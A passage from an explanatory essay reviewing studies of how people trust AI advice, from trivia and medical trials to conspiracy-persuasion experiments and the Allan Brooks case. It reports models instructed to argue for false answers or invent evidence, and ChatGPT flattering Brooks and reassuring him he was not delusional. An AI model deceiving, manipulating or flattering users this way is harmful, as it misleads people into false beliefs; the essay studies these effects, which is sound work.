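In both sets of experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than current leading models usually are. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six film questions to three better models in July 2026, all three got the car that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* wrong, but ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave answers to the other five that the researchers' key would accept. Copying the AI lost participants most of their right answers in the experiment, but copying either of these two models would have given them five out of six, about three times as many as people got right alone.

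The puzzles lead to a similar conclusion. If the chatbot had been right on 95% of them and people had behaved as they did in the first experiment, people would have solved 69% of the puzzles, compared with the 46% they solved alone.

Current models still make mistakes on hard factual questions, and they differ in how often they say they don't know. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law and health, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% of the questions right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. If an AI says it doesn't know, a person who copies it will say so too. Step 3.5 Flash's recorded answers contained no such admissions, so the film experiments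 can't show how people respond to them.

Nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. If it does, most of the answers people give will be correct, and declining to answer would often have been the worse choice. The remaining errors could still be serious in medicine or law, where a wrong answer does far more harm than the loss of 10 cents. Experiments with film trivia and logic puzzles cannot show how much more carefully people would check an answer about their own health.

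## Experiments in which a machine argues back

In the film experiments, people saw an answer and could only accept or reject it. In a conversation, they can object and ask for evidence, which might expose a bad answer or give the machine more chances to persuade them. Someone who talks to the same chatbot several times could also learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested both possibilities in the four experiments that included the canoe question.

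### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated how sure they were. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and the correct answers were often counterintuitive. For example, a helium balloon inside a car moves forward when the car speeds up. The students got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

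Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. She felt sure of her answers to the first four, two of which were wrong, and the advisor disagreed with two of the four. The researchers had it argue for the correct answer on all four questions with some students, on two with others and on none with the rest. On the fifth question, which the student felt unsure about, the advisor always argued against her answer, and it was right for about half of the students.

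The student wrote first and could keep talking for up to five minutes. She then answered the question again and learned the correct answer. The instructions warned her that the adviser might be wrong, but didn't mention that it was an AI or that the researchers had told it which side to take.

On the fifth question, 95% of students ended up with the adviser's answer if it had been right all four times before, 80% if it had been right twice, and 61% if it had never been right. Some of this switching would have happened anyway, because people who are unsure often change their answer when asked again. The researchers put that share at about 40%, so even the adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded some people.

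The students learned something from the never-right adviser's record. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose again on the fifth question, probably because students had so little confidence in their own answers to it.

### What happens without an answer key

The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students didn't learn the correct answers. On the fifth question the adviser persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had never been right.

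Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation and relied on it less only when they could see its mistakes. The researchers had expected students to start out wary and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable.

The student had some reason to rely equally on good and bad advisers in this situation. Each adviser agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, however accurate it was, so she couldn't judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with her. If she also couldn't tell its true answers from its false ones, she had no evidence of how accurate it was.

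Students could sometimes tell true answers from false ones, though. In the third experiment, those who got no feedback gave in to 81% of the true answers they had disagreed with at first, but to only 48% of the false ones. Yet students whose adviser was never right, and who had often resisted it, relied on it just as much in the last conversation as students whose adviser was always right. They seem to have doubted particular claims without concluding much about the source. The researchers suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their answers but not sure enough to call the adviser unreliable. There was some reason for that caution, since people in these experiments were so often sure of wrong answers.

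### Talking people out of correct answers

The first two experiments ended with questions on which students had little to lose by switching answers. The third, with 420 students, compared conversations to one-line hints. It ended with a question that students had answered correctly and were 95% sure of on average, and the adviser always argued against their answer. The researchers randomly decided who would get feedback.

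| Last question | Correct answers shown? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had never been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Sure and correct, hint only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Sure and correct, hint only | No | 19% | 16% |

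The percentages are the shares of students who ended up with the adviser's answer. When students knew the right answer and had watched the adviser fail four times, 21% switched, which is not reliably more than chance would produce. Without feedback, students ended up with the never-right adviser's answer slightly more often than the always-right adviser's, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

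When the adviser had a good record, even its bare hints were more persuasive, provided students got feedback. This suggests that students were mainly learning whether the adviser's answer was a good clue. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the adviser's record changed students' confidence more after conversations (37 percentage points) than after hints (18 points), a difference that was just statistically significant.

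These students earned course credit whether they were right or wrong. With money at stake, they might have resisted more, as people did in the puzzle experiments when they got both pay and feedback.

### How far should four errors lower your trust?

A simple estimate of an adviser's accuracy is the share of its answers that were correct, counting some imaginary answers that represent what you believed beforehand. Someone with no idea how accurate the adviser is can start with one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one, which is called a flat prior. Her estimate starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/6, or 17%, after four wrong answers.

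Most people have used a chatbot and found it fairly good. Suppose a student's experience is equivalent to nine successes and one failure. She starts by expecting 90% accuracy, and after four more errors she expects 9/14, or about 64%.

On the last question in the first experiment, the expected 40% rate of switching amounts to treating a student's own answer as 60% likely to be right. If she thinks the adviser is 64% accurate and it disagrees with her, the chance that it is right is

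(40% × 64%) / (40% × 64% + 60% × 36%) = 54%

so she should switch, though only just. If she started with the flat prior, the same calculation gives 12%, and she should keep her answer. By this standard, many of the 61% who went along with the never-right adviser could have been behaving sensibly.

The students who were 95% sure had less justification for following the adviser. Even with the more generous prior, the adviser's answer would be only about 9% likely to be right. However, they had just learned from feedback that they were wrong on two of the four other questions they felt sure about. A student who concluded that her answer was no better than a guess would be right to follow an adviser that was 64% accurate.

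Both priors leave out the possibility that the adviser is wrong on purpose, or that it always fails on this kind of question. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance of this, and that otherwise the adviser is right nine times in ten. An ordinary adviser would make four errors in a row only once in 10,000 times. After seeing four in a row, she should be about 99% sure that her adviser is always wrong on such questions. Even if she had started at one in 10,000, she should now put the chance at about 50%. An adviser that is always wrong is very useful on a question with two possible answers, because she can pick the one it argues against.

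The consent form in these experiments said that the study involved some deception, so participants wouldn't have been paranoid to see a 1% chance that the adviser was consistently wrong. Relying on an adviser that was never right was therefore reasonable only for someone who didn't consider that possibility. Such reliance is more excusable at home, where few people expect their chatbot to argue for false answers on purpose.

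### Mistakes or deception

After the conversations, Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely that somebody had told it to argue for a wrong answer. With feedback, students rated the never-right adviser at 5.7 out of 7 for errors and 5.9 for deception, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for the always-right adviser. They could tell that something was wrong with the never-right adviser, but not whether it was making errors or had been told to mislead them. Without feedback, students thought the never-right adviser was less likely to have made errors than the one that was right half the time.

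An honest mistake and a lie can look identical in a five-minute chat, so the ratings don't show that students reasoned badly. The difference still matters for what people do next, because an adviser that is bad at probability puzzles may be fine on grammar, while one that is working against you could mislead you about anything.

### Learning from easier questions and longer records

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Some people took it alone. Others chatted about each question with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another participant, who earned money for persuading them. The persuader argued for the correct answer on about half of the questions, chosen at random, and for the wrong one on the rest.

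People gave Claude's answer 89% of the time when it argued for the truth and 46% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The figures for human persuaders were 85% and 35%. This looks like a huge advantage for the truth, but people working alone already got 70% right. Compared with them, people got 12 percentage points more right when Claude argued for the truth and 15 points fewer when it argued against it. (These figures don't line up exactly with the 89% and 46%, partly because about a third of the questions were forecasts with no known answer at the time.)

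Claude's true arguments had fewer answers to change than its false ones, because people alone got only 30 out of 100 questions wrong. The true arguments corrected a net 12 of those 30, or about 40%, while the false arguments spoiled a net 15 of the 70 that people got right, or about 21%. By this measure, true arguments were roughly twice as effective.

Over the ten questions, participants also became less likely to accept Claude's false answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their acceptance of its true answers didn't fall significantly. After staying at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, participants went along with Claude less often (60% of the time, compared with 73%). Unlike in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, doubting a claim seemed to make people doubt its source.

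The quiz included some very easy questions, which may explain the difference. One asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. Anyone who hears a chatbot argue for Lassie knows that something is wrong with the chatbot. Alternatively, people who resist once may simply be more stubborn and would have resisted later anyway. But Liu and colleagues found no such drop among people who had resisted a human persuader, so stubbornness probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

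With enough feedback, people can learn what an adviser's confidence means, as well as whether the adviser is good or bad. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's opinion on which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right, and found out immediately. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so participants could succeed only by working out what the AI's confidence meant.

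Participants learned to discount the AI's confidence when it was overconfident. They judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. They had more trouble when high confidence was a sign of error. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them hadn't learned the pattern by the last 20 rounds.

That is encouraging for tasks that supply dozens of quick verdicts, such as a spam filter's decisions, but most questions to a chatbot don't.

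### Human advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the students with American adults recruited online, whose average age was 37. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then. Everyone got feedback, and for some participants the adviser was another participant with the same instructions.

When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of them and human advisers persuaded 50%. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. A good record therefore made GPT-5 more persuasive but had little or no effect for human advisers.

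Participants noticed that the human advisers who always gave right answers were seldom wrong, but rated them 4.3 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 5.4 for GPT-5 with the same record. The humans may have scored lower because they explained right answers badly. When they argued for a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. For example, one said that helium lets a balloon defy gravity.

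This makes some sense, because a person who gives the right answer for a silly reason may have been lucky and could easily be wrong next time. But in this experiment the researchers had decided in advance which answers would be right, so the quality of an explanation didn't predict whether the next answer would be.

GPT-5's success also doesn't seem to depend on flattery. It flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive. Jones and colleagues did find that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuasion, but that may be partly because advisers flatter people who are already starting to agree.

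The experiment confirms that adults who are not students can learn from a machine's record when they get feedback. Every group got feedback, so the finding that people learn almost nothing without it is still based only on students at one American university.

### When the truth has an advantage

People who hope that conversation will sort true claims from false ones are counting on a truth advantage, where persuaders succeed more often when they argue for true claims. To measure this advantage fairly, Jones and colleagues combined conversations in which an adviser's record was unrelated to whether it was telling the truth in the current conversation.

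In first conversations, people were 90% sure of their answers on average. Among those who disagreed with the AI, it persuaded 82% when it argued for the truth and 60% when it argued for a falsehood. In last conversations, where many people were unsure, it persuaded 81% and 78%.

Confidence explains most of this difference. The researchers estimate a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% sure of their answer and 17 points among people who were 90% sure. Almost all of it comes from people who were right to begin with:

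| Person's original answer | AI's success if she is 50% sure | AI's success if she is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

Confidence protected people somewhat from persuasion when their answer was right, but hardly at all when it was wrong. People who were right probably often had a good reason, which they could raise in conversation and the AI then had to explain away. The results with hints support this explanation. Hints gave people nothing to argue with, and people who received them were no more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, even when they felt sure of it.

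Knowledge therefore protects people only a little. People who were right and 90% sure still gave in more than half the time. They also can't tell from their confidence whether they have that protection, because being sure of a wrong answer feels the same as being sure of a right one.

The truth advantage was larger when the persuader was human. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded on the last question 65% of the time when they argued for the true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Humans did worst when they had to defend a false answer that they believed was false, persuading 26% of people.

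Language models seem to have less trouble arguing for a false position, and newer ones may have less still. GPT-4.5 did sometimes give up. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10. When told to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of conversations and admitted that the answer was day 9. GPT-5 never gave up, but the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. A model that follows its instructions more faithfully is less likely to expose a false claim by giving up on it.

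All of these results come from models instructed to defend a particular answer. An ordinary chatbot that gets something wrong usually has no such instruction, and may back down more easily when someone objects. On the other hand, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 may have argued better for the truth because it was usually the answer they would have given anyway. If so, that advantage would disappear when the model itself is mistaken.

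### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that people believed conspiracy theories less after talking with a chatbot that argued against those theories. The result was hopeful because it suggested that facts could change minds on a subject where many people had stopped expecting them to.

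The same three researchers and others later tested whether a chatbot could instead promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans for four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged 91% of them false.

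In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The safeguards made little difference, as belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9 with ordinary GPT-4o.

This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that the truth has little advantage among unsure people, since participants had to be unsure about their theory to take part. The two sides differed in ways the averages don't show. Arguments against a theory, which favored the truth, moved 16% of people by at least 40 points. Arguments for one moved only 7% that far, but were better at producing small shifts.

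Participants' own opinion of the arguments would not have helped them tell which case to trust. They rated the AI's case for a conspiracy theory as slightly stronger than its case against one (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5). They also said the case for it told them more they hadn't heard before, as invented evidence usually does.

### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third study, Costello and colleagues gave ordinary GPT-4o the same task but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%.

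Part of the improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14 points on average in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect on belief was about 64% as large as before, mainly because it chose true facts that sounded suspicious and left out the context. A listener who checked every statement would have found most of them accurate and could still have ended up with a false belief.

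The comparison with ordinary GPT-4o uses separately recruited groups, so some of the difference could come from the participants. But the difference is large, and the effect of arguing against the theories barely changed, so the instruction is the most likely cause.

Models differ in whether they need such an instruction. In the fourth study, the researchers gave four newer models, with their normal safeguards, permission to invent evidence. When asked to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 23, 16 and 21 points. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and in some it refused. Belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

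Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most even though only 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. This is another sign that a case for something false can be persuasive without many false claims.

The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After one of the models argued for it, that proportion rose by 9 points at most. Nobody published anything, but the answers suggest that people are more careful about what they would say in public than about what they come to believe.

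### Undoing the damage

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues tried to correct any false beliefs the AI had given participants. Those whose AI had argued for a theory read a notice that it might have used false information, then had a second conversation in which another AI rebutted the false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

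People could be talked out of a belief as easily as they were talked into it, which is good news. But they had just learned that the earlier AI might have misled them, and the study can't separate the effect of that notice from that of the second conversation. Outside an experiment, someone who has heard a convincing case for a false claim gets no such notice and may never hear the other side.

The correction also came within minutes, before participants had time to repeat the claim to friends or build other beliefs on it. Jones and colleagues likewise measured people's answers straight after each conversation. We can't tell from either team's results how many people would still believe the false claim a month later if nobody corrected it.

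## When a human expert and a machine disagree

Suppose the report on your lung scan contains two readings. The radiologist measures a nodule at 7 millimetres, thinks it is probably harmless and suggests another scan in six months. An AI system measures it at 9 millimetres, classifies it as suspicious and recommends more imaging now. You can't read the scan yourself, so you face Goldman's problem of a novice choosing between two experts, except that one expert is a machine.

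Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine one of four versions of this situation and choose between the two follow-ups:

| Radiologist's reading | AI's reading | Chose more imaging now |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | None | 37% |
| Low risk | Low risk | 37% |
| Low risk | Medium risk | 52% |
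| Medium risk | Low risk | 64% |

People paid attention to both the AI and the radiologist but gave the radiologist more weight. Compared with a scan that both rated low risk, a warning from the AI alone raised the share who wanted immediate imaging by 15 percentage points, and a warning from the radiologist alone raised it by 28. In the reports, a low reading meant a 1–2% risk of cancer and a medium reading meant 5–15%. Someone who trusted both equally would estimate about 6%, which is still in the medium range, so leaning toward the more worrying reading makes some sense.

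Participants also rated the radiologist out of 10. The one who recommended less testing than the AI got 6.8, while the others got about 7.5, including the one who recommended more testing than the AI. Nobody learned which reading was correct, so participants marked the radiologist down just for being less cautious than the AI.

The AI's agreement did not measurably improve the radiologist's rating. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports a different response among patients who consult chatbots about their own symptoms. One man with stomach pain suspected a virus, but both the AI and his doctor blamed his recent diet, and he said he trusted the doctor more as a result. Perhaps agreement matters more when it contradicts what the patient expected, although people's accounts of why they trust someone are weaker evidence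 than a randomised experiment.

*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, another American experiment, found that merely mentioning a doctor's use of AI lowered trust in the doctor. Madanay and colleagues found no such drop when the radiologist and the AI agreed, possibly because their participants could see that the radiologist had made her own reading.

### When the machine catches the expert's mistake

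*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the human expert is plainly wrong. In a simulation made of screenshots and messages, 157 participants each played a student planning a semester's courses with a human advisor. They could not check the schedule themselves.

For about half of the participants, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the advisor didn't notice at first. The advisor then found the problem in a rule book, or asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from an AI that was monitoring the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Afterwards they rated how likely they would be to use the advisor again, from 1 to 7:

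| Who checked the schedule | Advisor made no mistake | Advisor made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| AI, when the advisor asked | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

An advisor's mistakes made people less willing to return and lowered their ratings of the advisor's expertise, integrity and goodwill. These effects looked smaller when an AI was involved, but the difference could be due to chance. People did not trust the AI more when it caught the mistake.

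Kim and colleagues suggest that clients hold the human responsible for the result, whoever does the checking. But they didn't ask participants about responsibility, and a simpler explanation is that the AI did its job in both situations, since it flagged the bad course and didn't flag the good ones. Catching a mistake is better evidence that the AI works, because a system that never flagged anything would also not flag a good schedule. But it is only one success, and the participants couldn't confirm it.

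The AI was right every time it intervened, so the experiment can't show how a machine's wrong correction affects trust in an advisor. The lung scan results suggest that it could make clients trust a good advisor somewhat less, because a client who can't tell who is right may take the disagreement itself as a bad sign.

### Patients judging medical advice on their own

People often ask a chatbot about their health when no doctor is there to contradict it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which 300 people were shown answers to medical questions from a language model or from doctors on an online forum. Participants rated the model's less accurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. They did no better than chance at guessing whether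 a doctor or an AI had written an answer.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because "low accuracy" included answers that most of the four physicians on the panel had marked "maybe" accurate. The doctors' answers were also short forum posts, some of them hard to follow, so matching them was not much of an achievement.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found laypeople somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. On average, participants judged the advice accurate 75% of the time when it was accurate and 23% of the time when it wasn't. Their judgment was therefore some evidence of accuracy, since they were about three times as likely to judge advice accurate when it was right as when it was wrong. The ratio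 for the invented novice who couldn't fault an argument was only 1.1.

How often people accepted bad advice varied a lot by topic. Only 11% accepted it for heartburn, but 36% did for headaches with disturbed vision, which can be a sign of something serious. The study used only five pieces of bad advice, and the researchers labelled them without asking a clinician, so we can't tell how typical they are of the mistakes a real chatbot makes.

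### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors should be harder to mislead, since they can check much of what a machine tells them about a patient. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this in the summer of 2025. "Automation bias" is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

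Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages include the three cases where no errors were planted, so the drop in the other three was probably about twice as large.

According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, trained doctors should have been able to identify the errors. So the doctors could have refuted these claims, as with the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's experiments. They didn't have to look at the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

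Training did not fully protect these doctors from flawed AI advice. It may still have helped, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have done. The trial also didn't include doctors working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy below its unaided level.

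Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

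When the AI's suggestions were correct, the beginners did almost as well as the veterans. A hospital whose AI was nearly always right would therefore find it hard to tell from results alone which of its radiologists could catch the AI's errors.

Experience can also reduce what doctors gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased output from the model helped much less.

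### Good advice that doctors turn down

Specialists may gain little from a machine because they already know the information it provides. But professionals also ignore advice that is better than their own judgment, as the experienced forecasters did in the study by Logg and colleagues.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A doctor could miss this benefit by rejecting a good answer or by never asking the question that would have produced it, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

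Later trials look more favourable to pairing doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI systems as sources of second opinions, summarises two of them. In 2025, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients, but took longer over them. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

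In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors who work in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw the choice of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

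The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions, since no group did so without CORA. Judging by the published counts, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers.

The dermatologists missed more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They didn't adopt the right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA was right and they were wrong, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. These results don't show that dermatologists should copy an AI in the clinic, because the questions came from public collections that the model may have seen during training, and patients don't arrive with a list of possible answers.

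### What a professional can check

Most of the laboratory participants in earlier sections had little to go on except how convincing an answer sounded. The doctors could check one part of CORA's case, by reading the passages and deciding whether they supported its answer. What they decided made a large difference:

| Doctor's view of the passages | CORA right, doctor wrong | Doctor then adopted CORA's answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong | Doctor then kept her answer |
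|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues are most concerned about the 23 cases in which a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. In 15 of them, the doctor abandoned a right answer. A passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact that would settle the question, and citing it makes a wrong answer look already checked. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so difficult questions may have led to both misleading passages and unsure doctors.

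Believing an answer that seemed well supported was still a good policy, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases in the top row. The 92% in the bottom row overstates how well the doctors did. When they saw no support for CORA's answers, they rejected nearly all of the wrong ones but also two-thirds of the right ones, and CORA was right twice as often as they were. A poor citation, like a flaw in an argument, is a reason to doubt an answer but doesn't show that it is false.

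Professionals may not be much better than laypeople at sorting good advice from bad. The doctors gave in to CORA 64% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and 35% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right, a gap of 29 percentage points. The gap was 33 points among students in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback, although they gave in more often to both kinds of advice. The comparison is rough because the tasks were very different: the students argued with a chatbot, while the doctors read citations. But it suggests that much of the benefit of expertise is that experts are more often right to begin with.

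A dermatologist immediately rejects an answer that contradicts something she knows well. The wrong answers she doesn't catch right away tend to be in areas she knows less well, where she is in much the same position as a layperson. She can still check facts, look for missing evidence or examine the patient again, but this takes time. The doctors in the CORA experiment had an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, less than two minutes each, including the reading. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

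### The price of overruling a machine

A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning also has to consider the consequences if the warning was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 73% held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%.

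Blaming the radiologist more is partly fair, because she had a warning and didn't act on it. How much the warning should count depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. The mock jurors seem to have understood this. When they learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 73% to 49%.

How the radiologist worked also affected the verdict. In a follow-up that Penn State described in 2026, nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she reviewed the scan once, but only 53% thought so if she reviewed it twice. She reached the same wrong conclusion either way. Hospitals could protect their radiologists by requiring two reviews, but this would use some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

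Other experiments have had similar results. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that lay jurors in the United States are more likely to hold doctors liable when the doctors reject an AI's recommendation. But a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI may also be held liable.

These risks depend on which way the machine errs. If a radiologist goes along with a false alarm, the patient gets an unnecessary scan and will probably never know it was unnecessary. Patients in the lung scan experiment did not think less of a radiologist who ordered more tests after the AI found nothing. But a radiologist who dismisses an alarm risks a lower opinion from the patient immediately, and a lawsuit if the alarm was right. Even a radiologist who knew exactly how accurate the AI was would therefore have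 a reason to follow too many of its alarms and too few of its all-clears. The doctors in the trials answered questions about written cases and could not be sued, so their results don't reflect this pressure.

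## Conversation records, case reports and surveys

The doctors in these trials answered questions that researchers had chosen, in sessions of little more than an hour. At home, people choose their own questions and can keep talking to a chatbot for weeks. Evidence about this kind of use comes mostly from chat logs, case reports and surveys.

### Allan Brooks and his new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2026). On May 6, 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked it what mathematicians are really finding when they work out more digits.

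*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a magazine article about the case, describes what followed. After 36 messages, ChatGPT told Brooks that the most advanced thinkers were only starting to have ideas like his. Together they developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers gain new properties over time. Brooks, who had not finished high school, ran code he couldn't read while ChatGPT guided him through each step. ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption that banks and governments depend on, and he warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He began to watch for a black van coming to take him away.

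None of the discoveries was real. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the conversation ran to more than a million words before Brooks stopped believing in the discoveries on May 24. Nolan also cites the New York Times investigation of August 2025, which found that Brooks had no history of mental illness.

### The checks he tried

Brooks had doubts from the first night, when he asked ChatGPT, "Do I sound crazy, or like someone who is delusional?" It answered that he didn't. A week later he asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role-play, and it said no. Throughout the three weeks, he kept asking whether he was crazy.

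These answers would have been evidence for Brooks's theory only if ChatGPT was more likely to reassure someone with a sound theory than someone with a worthless one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and told him he was special in 91%.

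Suppose ChatGPT would reassure everyone with a sound theory and 86% of people with a worthless one. Its reassurance then multiplies the odds that the theory is sound by 100/86, or about 1.16. If Brooks's theory had a one in a million chance of being sound before he asked, it had a 1.16 in a million chance afterwards. Asking again added even less, because the same model was answering within the same flattering conversation. If ChatGPT had ever told him that he sounded delusional, that would have been strong evidence, because it so rarely disagreed with him.

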